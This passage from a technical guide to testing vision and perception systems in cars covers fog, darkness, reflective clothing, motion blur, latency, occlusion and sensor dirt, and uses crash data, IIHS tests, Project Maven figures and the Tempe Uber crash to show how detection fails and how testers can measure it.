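If a coat has a clear-air contrast of 0.5 and a detector needs 0.1 (both invented figures), the detection distance is 0.54·V, or 54 metres at a visibility of 100 metres. Detecting the coat at 92 metres would require a visibility of about 170 metres, and detecting it at the wet-road distance of 124 metres would require about 230. In thin fog the measured curve will flatten, because the pedestrian becomes too small in the picture before she becomes too faint. If halving the visibility cuts the distance by much more than half, loss of contrast is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the tester should look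 for another cause, such as too little fog in the network's training data.

Halls that can produce artificial fog are usually much shorter than 124 metres. Contrast in fog depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so a dummy at 25 metres in 27-metre visibility has the same contrast as one at 92 metres in 100-metre visibility, but the nearer dummy is nearly four times as tall in the picture. A fog hall can therefore test weak contrast, but not weak contrast combined with small size.

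The last tests combine conditions. If a system detects the dummy at 120 metres in clear daylight, 60 on an unlit road and 54 in daytime fog, applying both proportional reductions gives an estimate of 27 metres for fog at night. Only a test in those conditions will show the actual distance, which may well be shorter because the headlamps light up the fog.

### Computed weather and real weather

Most published results on perception in bad conditions come from digitally corrupted images. The practice goes back largely to ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark that applies noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to ordinary photographs at five strengths. The main advantage of this method is that each corrupted image can be compared with its original. If a network recognises the object only in the original, the corruption caused the error. The labels also remain as accurate as they were for the originals.

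Simulated conditions have two weaknesses that matter to a tester. The first is that a strength of 3 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any instrument reading, so it can't be used to define a car's operating conditions. *FogDrive* avoids this by giving visibility in metres. The second, which every simulation shares, is that effects outside the model are missing. The usual fog equation, for example, assumes that fog has the same thickness and brightness throughout the scene. *Into the Fog* (2024) applies it to people in a brightly lit square at night, where real fog would glow around each lamp. Programs also tend to add darkness or noise to finished pictures, whereas a real camera in the dark first collects too few photons and then sharpens, smooths and compresses the result.

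ACDC, a street-scene dataset from 2021, contains photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night, and pairs them with pictures of the same places in clear conditions. The pairing helps with labelling, because if fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, it also hides her from the person who labels the image. But the traffic changes between the two visits, so the pairs don't match exactly. Few datasets record how thick the fog was, and people don't usually collect data in the worst weather.

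*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 contest with 143 teams in five tracks. One track tested vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, on driving scenes with blur, bad weather and blocked views. The organisers' starting model scored 43.5 out of 100 overall, and the winning team's system scored 61.0. Single scores like these can conceal differences in robustness.

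The winner's overall score was 17.5 points higher than the starting model's, but it did worse on some types of question. In the second phase, which carried 80% of the final score, the winner scored 57.7 on open questions about objects, compared with 21.7 for the starting model. On multiple-choice questions about what the cameras showed, the winner got 53.1% right and the starting model 78.6%. The winner also answered every question about the image corruption correctly, so a system can identify damage to an image and still misread the scene. Another language model graded the open answers, so part of the gain there may come from better phrasing. The leaderboard does not include scores for undamaged versions of the same images, so it does not show how much the damage lowered each system's score.

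### Pedestrian braking at night

Crash data can show whether a perception system prevents crashes on real roads, which image benchmarks don't measure. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, compares cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

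Cautious drivers may be more likely to buy automatic emergency braking, which would make the system seem more effective than it is. The abstract of *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* describes two safeguards against this bias. The researchers used models on which the system was optional, so they could compare otherwise similar cars with and without it. They also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot influence. If owners of equipped cars drove more carefully or drove less, both types of crash should have been rarer among them.

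The 27% average hides the system's failure in the dark because it counts all crashes equally, and crashes in the dark are deadlier. IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022) reports a 32% to 33% reduction in crashes in daylight or under streetlights, but also reports that over a third of pedestrian deaths occur on dark, unlit roads. If the same percentages held for fatal crashes, which IIHS and HLDI do not claim, the system would prevent only about a fifth of deaths. They asked the US regulator to require braking that works in all light. The section "Weighing a miss against a false alarm" discusses the rule.

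IIHS then began testing cars on a dark track. Four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned the lowest rating or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). One of the four was the Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model that later failed to brake in Philadelphia. The results are consistent because the track test used a pedestrian dummy, while in Philadelphia the Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph and hit a stationary car. A buyer would therefore have been wrong to take the rating as proof that the car detects obstacles well at night in general.

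The technology has since improved. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* summarises tests by the American motoring organisation AAA in which the share of night-time collisions avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. This makes the 2022 crash study a poor guide to new cars. But cars still hit the dummy in 40% of the 2025 night-time tests, even though it moved as planned on a test track. Track results also can't show how far deaths on unlit roads have fallen.

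### The reflective jacket

Road workers wear reflective clothing at night so that drivers will see them. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, January 2025) reports a test of whether braking systems also detect people wearing it. An adult-sized dummy crossed the path of three 2023 car models travelling at 25 mph. It wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The researchers tested each outfit with no road lighting, with 10 lux at the crosswalk and with the federally recommended 20 lux. The table gives the average reduction in speed with low beams, where 100% means that the car stopped in time.

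| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
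| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%. Neither slowed at all for a dummy with reflective strips, even at 20 lux, where the Mazda lost most of its speed for a dummy in plain black. The Subaru avoided a collision in all but one run, so a car on sale at the time could do the task. The test speed of 25 mph was also undemanding, since a car needs only about 22 metres to stop from it under the dry-road assumptions used earlier.

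The reason the strips defeated two of the systems is unknown. The strips reflect headlamp light straight back to the car, so they may have saturated parts of the image or broken the body's outline into bright bars that were absent from the network's training data. IIHS suggests that the moving strips confused the sensors, but doesn't claim to know how. Speed reduction alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that the camera detected the dummy and a later step discarded the detection. A manufacturer could find out from the system's internal log. AAA's 2025 tests also used high-visibility clothing, and its effects at night ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, so the problem is not limited to one laboratory's tests.

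More light did not always help. With the dummy in white, the Honda CR-V cut its speed by an average of 95% at 10 lux but 62% at 20 lux. Some of that gap may be chance because the number of runs was limited, but a tester can't assume that a car that passes at 10 lux will pass at 20. Clothing should also be a separate test condition. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the IIHS night-time test, where the standard dummy wore a black shirt and blue trousers.

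### Military image recognition in snow

Project Maven, a US military programme that has used AI since 2017 to find objects in drone and satellite pictures, performed worse in snow. According to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and York (2024) repeats in *NYT*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. The figures don't cover false alarms, and it is unclear whether the soldiers also had to work with snowy images.

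The networks' training on other landscapes is a more likely cause of the drop in snow than lack of contrast, since a dark tank stands out well on fresh snow. Évidence from a place without snow supports this. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Both drops look like the distribution shift described in the first section.

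Retraining helped, which also suggests that the information was in the pictures. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that detection scores had fallen sharply in Ukraine, to between 10% and 30%. She said they started to recover after the team collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had the suppliers retrain their models, but she gave no figure for the recovery. It is unclear whether Bloomberg's 30% dates from before or after that work, so the two accounts may describe the same episode.

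Later figures on errors are scarce and measure other things. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early use in Somalia. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, analysts would have to reject 1,000 false detections over an area of 100 square kilometres. None of these figures can be compared with the 30%, since one could fall while another rose.

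Use of Maven has grown enormously. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the platform with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, but gives no recognition rate for any terrain or weather. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that the agency overseeing Maven's image models had started a program to assess the accuracy and reliability of such models. Outsiders can't tell whether the system is still weak in snow without published results by season and landscape.

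### What the remedies gain and cost

More light is the best-documented remedy for errors in the dark. In the IIHS test, with the dummy in black and no road lighting, switching from low to high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. However, cars can't always use high beams because they dazzle oncoming drivers. Street lighting of 20 lux also helped both cars when the dummy wore black, but helped neither when the dummy wore reflective strips.

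Training on bad conditions works when the image contains enough information but the network has not learned to use it, as Maven's partial recovery suggests. This training takes data and time. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images, and The Wire China mentions a labelling contract worth $700 million. Adding computed fog to clear recordings is far cheaper because the labels already exist. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this, though it again assumes uniform fog. The RoboSense winner also trained on corrupted images, and its multiple-choice score dropped. The team changed several other things at the same time, so the training may not have caused the drop, but the result is a reason to repeat the clear-weather and simple tests after any such training.

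Image enhancement tries to correct the picture before it reaches the network. For fog, it can reverse the equation and compute J = (I − A(1 − t))/t. Dividing by t restores the contrast but multiplies the camera's noise by 1/t. At 92 metres in 100-metre fog, t is about 0.06, so the noise grows roughly sixteenfold. The program also has to estimate t and A from the foggy picture, and errors in those estimates create false edges. Enhancement can still help a network trained only on clear images, because it makes the input more like those images. A supplier who offers it should show that it lengthens the detection distance on the same recordings without adding false alarms, because a picture can look better to a person without improving detection.

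High-dynamic-range cameras combine several exposures, or use special chips, to record bright and dark areas together. *SoK* (2024), a study of vehicle camera security, describes a small test in which researchers placed a stop sign ten metres from a camera and aimed a laser rangefinder at the lens from just below the sign. The detector missed the sign completely. With high dynamic range switched on, it detected the sign again with a confidence of 0.99. But the laser had also made the detector misclassify a building as a train, and high dynamic range only lowered the confidence of that error from 0.99 to 0.97.

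Combining exposures helps less in ordinary scenes. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) compared ways of setting the exposure at light levels from 10 to 500 lux and found that combining exposures did not detect cars noticeably better on average than the best single exposure. The scenes typically had a dynamic range of about 500 to 1, which one exposure nearly covers, so the result doesn't apply to a tunnel mouth. *Autoregressive High-Order Finite Difference Modulo Imaging* (2025) uses a newer approach, in which a sensor cell that fills up restarts from zero and software works out how many times it did so. This improved detection on driving images at three levels of simulated saturation, but the tests involved no real sun or lens flare. Taking exposures one after another also causes mismatches between them, because a car at 100 km/h moves 28 centimetres in ten milliseconds.

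Thermal cameras detect heat rather than visible light, so they work in darkness, and low sun does not blind them as it does an ordinary camera. However, dirt and rain can reach a lens mounted outside the windscreen, and thick fog absorbs and scatters heat radiation too. A fair trial would repeat the IIHS runs with and without the thermal camera, on a cold night and on a warm one, when pedestrians contrast less with their surroundings. The dummy's exposed parts would be heated to skin temperature. An unheated dummy would make the camera look useless, and one that is warm all over would make it look better than it is, because a winter coat hides most of a real pedestrian's heat.

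## Testing with movement

Movement causes errors at three points in a perception system. An object can blur while the camera collects light, a sensor that reads the image line by line can distort the object's shape, and the object can move on before the software finishes computing. Each error needs a different fix. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but not the distortion, and even with both corrected, a result that arrives half a second late gives the object's old position.

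### Blur within one frame

The focal length f, measured in pixels, converts real sizes into image sizes. An object one metre wide at a distance of z metres covers f/z pixels. If it moves sideways at speed v during an exposure of e seconds, it travels ve metres and smears over

b = f·v·e/z

pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an exposure of 20 ms, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s at a distance of 20 metres smears over 2,000 × 1.5 × 0.02 / 20 = 3 pixels. She is about 50 pixels wide at that distance, so the blur is small. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives a longer formula that includes the angle between the object's path and the image plane. Near the middle of the picture, blur shrinks roughly with the cosine of that angle, so a person walking at 60 degrees to the image plane smears half as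 much.

The 3-pixel figure assumes a stationary camera. If a car and a pedestrian are on course to collide and neither changes speed or direction, she stays at the same bearing from the car, so her image grows but hardly moves sideways. Her walking therefore blurs her image mainly when the car is going to miss her.

A turning camera is different because the whole picture moves. At a turn rate of ω radians per second, the blur is

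b = f·ω·e.

A car turning at 20 degrees (0.35 radians) a second blurs everything in its camera image by 2,000 × 0.35 × 0.02 = 14 pixels, whatever the distance. A car turns this fast when it takes an ordinary street corner with a radius of 24 metres at 30 km/h. On a dry road it can stop from that speed in about 14 metres. A pedestrian at that distance is about 70 pixels wide, so the blur may distort her outline without hiding her. On a motorway bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car at 100 km/h turns at about 3 degrees a second. The blur is only 2 pixels, but a pedestrian at the stopping distance of 92 metres is only 11 pixels wide.

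Motion blur is worse in the dark because the camera needs a longer exposure. If 1 ms is long enough in daylight, a camera with a twentieth of the light needs 20 ms to collect as many photons, and the blur at the street corner grows from 0.7 pixels to 14. The camera can amplify the signal instead, but this adds noise, as *DiffPhysCam* (2025) notes. The exposure program in *Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (2017) lengthened the exposure to 25.5 ms before it raised the amplification. Current cameras may follow a different rule, so testers should log the exposure time and amplification for every frame.

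A camera that looks down at the road from a height of 60 cm can measure a vehicle's own speed, but it needs short exposures because the road moves quickly through its view. *Planar Velocity Estimation for Fast-Moving Mobile Robots Using Event-Based Optical Flow* (2025) calculates that at 40 m/s, keeping the relative blur below 1% requires exposures of at most 0.17 ms.

### Sensors that read line by line

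Many cameras record the rows of an image one after another, which engineers call a rolling shutter. According to *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the cameras and lidars on self-driving cars typically work this way. If a camera takes 20 ms to read from top to bottom, a turn at 20 degrees a second shifts the last row by 14 pixels relative to the first, so a lamp post appears to lean. *Single-View Rolling-Shutter SfM* (2026) adds that straight lines generally become curves and that the same point can appear several times in one image.

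Shortening the exposure doesn't correct this distortion, because the rows still record different moments. *Moment-Reenacting* (2026) reports only moderate blur in rolling-shutter images, even of fast trains, because each row has a short exposure. Such an image can be fairly sharp and still show the object in the wrong shape.

A slight lean probably matters less to a detector than to software that calculates positions from the image. During those 20 ms, the car's heading changes by 0.4 degrees, which corresponds to 35 cm at a distance of 50 metres. With lidar the error can be larger. If a scan takes 100 ms, a car at 100 km/h moves 2.8 metres between the first point and the last, so the software has to correct each point for when it was measured. Making the same correction for a camera requires knowing its readout time. *Rolling Shutter Camera Self-Calibration* (Zhang, Rabbani and colleagues,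 2026) proposes a way to measure this time without the calibration targets or special hardware that existing methods need. A simulator that records all rows at the same instant will omit these errors.

### From a detection to a confirmed track

Tracking software often requires several detections before it accepts an object as real. If a detector reports a nonexistent object in 1% of frames at random, the chance of three such errors in a row is one in a million. However, the software will still accept a shadow that resembles a pedestrian for two seconds.

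Waiting costs time, and the cost rises steeply as detection becomes less reliable. If the detector finds a pedestrian in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the average number of frames until it has found her k times in a row is

(1 − pᵏ) / (pᵏ(1 − p)).

Getting three detections in a row takes an average of 3.7 frames when the chance of detection in each frame, p, is 0.9, and 14 frames when p is 0.5. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 10 metres in 3.7 frames and 39 metres in 14. In real video, misses tend to come in runs, so three detections in a row will sometimes take much longer than the average. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, put the extra decision time for partly hidden or poorly lit road users at up to 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 to 6.9 metres in that time.

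The tracker must also determine whether a new box belongs to an object it is already tracking. If it requires the class to match, a change from "bicycle" to "pedestrian" starts a new track, which has no speed estimate until the object's position is recorded a second time. Testers should therefore log track numbers as well as boxes. A pedestrian with a box in every frame but five track numbers in three seconds gets a perfect detection score, even though the software never followed her long enough to predict her path.

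### How delay turns into metres

Frame rate and latency are different quantities. A system that works on several frames at once can produce 30 results a second, each describing the world as it was 200 ms earlier. If a supplier quotes only the frame rate, the buyer can't tell how long the delay is.

*ADPerf* (2025) measured the delay in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Apollo's 3D obstacle detection took 116 ms on average, so it could process 8.6 lidar scans a second, while 20 arrived. If it kept every scan, about 11 would be waiting after one second, and processing them would take another 1.3 seconds. The software therefore has to discard scans or fall further behind. Autoware took 128 ms and dropped 6.8% of its lidar frames.

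*Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a delay of 100 ms as a widely used upper limit for city driving, but its own onboard system produced only about five updates a second. Some of the newest driving models are far slower. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) presents a method for speeding up two of them. On an NVIDIA computer made for vehicles, the method cut SimWAM's average delay from 1.7 to 0.87 seconds and DriveWAM's from 5.1 to 3.7 seconds. The table gives the distance a car travels during each delay.

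| System | Delay | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 3D obstacle detection | 116 ms | 1.6 m | 3.2 m |
| Autoware, 3D obstacle detection | 128 ms | 1.8 m | 3.6 m |
| Onboard system with five updates a second | about 200 ms | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| SimWAM, accelerated | 870 ms | 12 m | 24 m |
| DriveWAM, accelerated | 3,733 ms | 52 m | 104 m |

The last two rows also include path-planning time, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Even so, a car that relied on either model would need a separate, faster system for emergency braking.

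Average response times hide the slowest responses, which are the most likely to cause a crash. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) presents a benchmark that reports accuracy together with tail latency, the delay that only a small share of responses exceed. Suppliers are still hard to compare because, as *SPARK* (2026) points out, developers rarely measure running times on the same hardware.

### Scoring the answer when it arrives

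Ordinary benchmarks compare a detector's boxes with the frame it analysed, however long the analysis took. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) proposed a stricter method in *Towards Streaming Perception*. The video plays at its real speed, and at each frame the benchmark compares the detector's latest finished answer with where the objects are at that moment, even if that answer is based on an earlier frame.

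The score was average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For a box of width w that lags sideways by s, this is (w − s)/(w + s), which falls below one half once s exceeds a third of w. A pedestrian half a metre wide, walking past a stationary camera at 1.5 m/s, moves a third of their width in 0.11 seconds.

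On street video at 30 frames a second, the score fell from 38.0 out of 100 to 6.2. Better scheduling, tracking and forecasting raised it to 17.8, and simulating unlimited processors raised it only to 20.3. One of the scheduling gains came from leaving the processor idle until the next frame arrived. Suppose a detector needs 60 ms per frame and frames arrive every 33 ms. When it finishes the first frame, the newest frame is already 27 ms old, so the result for that frame would be 87 ms old when it was ready. If the detector waits 7 ms for the next frame, the result will be only 60 ms old.

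These scores come from the detectors and processors of 2020. *StreamYOLO*, the detector in *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), was trained to predict the boxes for the next frame instead of the current one. *DaDe* (2022) warned that this can fail when processing takes too long, because the predicted frame has already passed by the time the output is ready.

Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026), in *Bend the Clock*, found a smaller loss on recordings of road traffic from event cameras, a type of sensor described below. A delay of 33 ms lowered one detector's score from 47.4 to 43.2. Almost all of the loss was on fast-moving objects. The score fell by 0.5 points for the third of objects that moved least in the image relative to their size, and by 10.1 points for the third that moved most. Extending each object's past motion with a Kalman filter, an older, standard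 method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements, recovered more than half of the loss and raised the overall score to 45.6. A network trained to predict ahead reached 46.2.

A real car may lose more than this. The researchers measured running times on a desktop graphics card and scored every answer at the same fixed delay. Prediction also can't help with a child still hidden behind a van, and its accuracy depends on the speeds in the training data. On recordings of drones, the predictive network's score fell from 44.9 to 5.6 when Sen and colleagues played the motion four times as fast. Training on mixed speeds raised the score at the faster speed to 23.2.

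### The Tempe crash second by second

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 detected her in time but kept losing track of her movement. The times, labels and predictions below are from the log the NTSB published, as is the car's distance of 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. The other distances are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
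|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 108 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 50 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 48 m | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 46 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
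| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's way |

At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44 mph and had 108 metres in which to stop. It needed about 28 metres if it braked at 7 m/s², the hardest its software allowed. But the software kept deleting the pedestrian's motion history during the label changes described in the first section. Even a stable label of "bicycle" might not have saved her, because the software expected bicycles to follow their lane.

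Uber also capped the increase in braking at 5 m/s² per second. Even with that cap, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just early enough.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within its braking limits, and the one-second suppression of braking began ("Weighing a miss against a false alarm" covers the reasons for such delays). Removing this delay, which has attracted much of the blame, would only have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength under the build-up limit, and the car had 1.2. If Uber had also used the limit of 20 m/s² per second that it adopted afterwards, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. The original design also ruled out full braking if it could reduce the severity of a collision but not prevent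 it. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

A human operator was supposed to catch such failures. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, because she was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact.

Two simulations suggest that the crash was avoidable. In one, Uber's September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the actual moment of impact. In the other, Volvo tested the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was off while Uber's system drove. The Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and direction, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It began braking only 0.2 seconds before the point at which Uber's software had recognised the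 emergency in the real crash, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Both companies had an interest in a good result, and Volvo's model assumed ideal sensors.

### Event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera independently sends a signal when its brightness has changed by a certain proportion, whereas a conventional camera takes pictures at fixed intervals. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that event cameras have a time resolution of 1 to 10 millionths of a second and a dynamic range of 120 to 140 decibels, or at least a million to one, compared with about a thousand to one for a conventional camera. Movement causes little blur because the pixels don't share a common exposure.

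Gehrig and Scaramuzza combined an event camera with an ordinary one taking 20 pictures a second. Changes in the scene reach the pair's output within 0.2 ms, as they would with a camera taking 5,000 pictures a second, but the pair produces only 4% more data than a car camera taking 45 pictures a second. Over the 50 ms between two pictures, a detector that used only images lost 10.8 points of average precision if it left its boxes in place and 6.4 points if it moved them in a straight line, while the combined detector lost none. However, an ordinary camera taking 120 pictures a second lost only 0.7 points. The pair's main advantage over that camera was that it produced 59% less data.

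The 0.2 ms also does not include computing time. The combined method cut the number of calculations by a factor of about 10,000, but on existing hardware it ran only 3.7 times faster than conventional processing. The fastest detector for which Sen and colleagues give a full set of timings took 30 ms on average.

Event cameras respond poorly to slow changes, which limits their use for braking. When a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a pedestrian standing 92 metres ahead, each side of her outline moves by less than 2 pixels a second in the image of the camera used above. Unless the car shakes, she will trigger few events, and the system will have to rely on the ordinary camera to detect her.

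*E-CHUM* (2025) reports that event cameras have moved from the laboratory to recordings on real roads, including night driving and the detection of pedestrians and cyclists. Sen and colleagues' 2026 driving results also come from recordings. They measure how well bounding boxes fit moving objects, but no car braked in response to those boxes, so the results can't show whether the system shortens stopping distance.

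### A test list

Testers should run the movement tests in the dimmest light the operating conditions allow, because exposures are longest there. The dummy's launcher, the perception software and the brake-pressure sensor should share one clock. To identify blur, the tester shortens the exposure and adds enough light to keep the picture equally bright. If the missed detection disappears, blur was the likely cause. To identify delay, the tester runs the recording through the same software without a time limit and checks whether the boxes are correct. If a position error remains and changes sides when the dummy crosses in the opposite direction, line-by-line readout is a likely cause.

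1. For speed, vary the car and the dummy separately, with the dummy at 1.5 m/s for a walker, 12 km/h for a runner and a typical cycling speed. Compare the distance of stable detection with the stopping distance at each car speed. Include speeds that the supplier did not use in training.
2. For crossing angle, send the dummy straight across from both sides, diagonally and along the lane. Add a dummy that pushes a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, and one that stops halfway. Record every change of label or track number, and the moment when the predicted path first enters the car's lane.
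3. For vibration, drive over rough paving or shake the camera mount while a sensor measures its rotation. Swinging by 0.1 degrees to either side 15 times a second causes up to 6 pixels of blur at 20 ms, more than half the width of a pedestrian at 92 metres. On the running legged robot in *LOVON* (2025), the detector missed its target in many frames although it was in view. Filtering out blurred frames and smoothing the confidence raised the share of usable frames by about 25%, but the software replaced each rejected frame with the last good one. A test of such a filter must count the age of the old frame as delay.
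4. For frame drops, delete 7% of frames at random, about the share that Autoware lost, and then runs of three, five and ten. Check whether the track keeps its number and speed across the gap. Repeat the approach in a crowded scene that loads the computer, and use the delay of the slowest 1% of answers, not the average, when calculating the stopping distance.

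## Testing with hidden objects and blocked sensors

A child near a parked car can be half hidden by it, completely hidden behind it, or in plain view of a camera that has mud on its lens. A better-trained network may find the half-hidden child, but no network can find one who is completely hidden, so the approaching car has to drive slowly enough to stop if she runs out. If the lens is muddy, it needs cleaning, or another sensor has to cover the same area. A buyer can't work out which remedy the system needs from a test report that groups all three cases under "occlusion", the research literature's word for obstruction.

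### Partly hidden objects

The visible share is the fraction of an object that the camera can see. To measure it for a pedestrian, labelers often draw one box around the visible part and another around where they think the whole body is, then divide the first area by the second. The second box is partly a guess. Datasets can also group visible shares into wide bands. The driving dataset nuScenes puts everything from 0% to 40% visible into one band, so a person visible from the chest up counts the same as one who shows only a hand.

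On a test track, the tester can measure how much of a dummy is hidden instead of guessing. The tester photographs the dummy from the camera's position, puts the obstacle in place, takes a second photograph and compares the number of dummy pixels in the two. The hidden share changes as the camera approaches, so the tester must repeat the measurement at several distances. For example, suppose a child 1.2 metres tall stands one metre behind a bonnet one metre high. A camera at a height of 1.4 metres sees the top 18% of her from 20 metres before the bonnet and the top 33% from two metres. The sample requirement quoted earlier, which covers only pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden, would exclude her until the camera was 2.5 metres from the bonnet.

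Detection gets worse as less of an object is visible, partly because fewer pixels remain. With the camera used in the previous section, the visible part of this child is about 21 pixels tall from 20 metres away, as tall as her whole body would be at about 115 metres. Detection also depends on which part is hidden. A network that relies heavily on legs may do well until a parked car hides them and then fail abruptly, so testers should hide the lower half, the upper half and one side in separate runs, keeping the visible share the same.

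The network may also detect a partly hidden person, but the software then deletes her box because it overlaps heavily with another. The limit is often set at an overlap of one half. At that setting, if one pedestrian stands behind another of the same size, the software discards one of their boxes whenever less than a third of the rear pedestrian is visible. More training pictures won't fix this, but a different removal rule might, and some newer detectors skip this step. Testers can tell which repair is needed by comparing the logged boxes from before and after removal.

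Testers should report recall separately for each range of visibility, measured by how much of the pedestrian is in view, at the stopping distance for the speed being tested. Otherwise the easy cases dominate the average. In a hypothetical test where 90% of pedestrians are in full view and 10% are mostly hidden, a system that finds 98% of the first group but only 40% of the second still has an overall recall of 92%. Tracking can help with a pedestrian who was in full view a moment earlier, because the software can maintain her track while she walks behind a van. To test this, the tester should move a dummy behind a van and out again, and check that the system keeps its track number and speed.

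### Dirt, water and ice on the sensor

Dirt on a lens blocks a fixed angle, so it hides more of the road at greater distances. A patch that blocks two degrees covers a width of 35 centimetres at 10 metres and 1.7 metres at 49 metres, enough to hide a standing adult. As the previous section explained, a pedestrian on a collision course stays at the same bearing from the car, so she stays behind the same patch of dirt as the car approaches. At 25 metres, the patch still covers half her height.

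*Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) applies artificial damage of this and other kinds to existing recordings from the nuScenes dataset. Those recordings suit the purpose because the car that made them carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar. The new dataset includes camera images that are already damaged, and programs that let users choose how to damage the radar and lidar data.

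| Sensor | Degradation | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt patches | Opacity 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| Camera | Water: smearing and droplets | Opacity 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| Camera | Hazy film | Blur filters from 15 to 251 pixels wide |
| Camera | Scratches | Patterns of varying severity |
| Radar | One of the five units off | A random unit in each frame |
| Radar | Missing points | 0% to 99% |
| Radar | Errors in position | Standard deviation of 0.1 to 2 metres |
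| Lidar | One side missing | Front, back, left or right |
| Lidar | A wedge missing | For example 30, 60 or 90 degrees |
| Lidar | Missing points | 0% to 99% |

The labels stay the same, so failing to report a car behind an opaque patch still counts as a miss. This is the right rule for a safety test because the car is still there.

Three networks did worse on the damaged data. SimpleBEV, which marks where vehicles are on an overhead plan of the scene, fell from 47.4 to 34.3 points, a loss of 28%. BEVCar, which draws the road layout on such a plan, fell from 70.9 to 60.1, or 15%. BEVFusion, which puts three-dimensional boxes around objects, fell from 56.6 to 48.6, or 14%. These losses don't show which network is most robust, because each had a different task and was scored on a different measure. The comparison also gives only one score on damaged data per network, so it doesn't show how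 much dirt each system tolerates.

The severity settings are a poor guide too. Kumar and colleagues measured how far each kind of damage lowered structural similarity, a score that compares the contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Dirt lowered it by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at the three opacity settings, and water by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45. The middle water setting is hardly worse than the mildest, so a supplier's claim to pass "moderate" water blur means very little more than a claim to pass "mild". The heaviest water lowers the score about as much as the lightest dirt.

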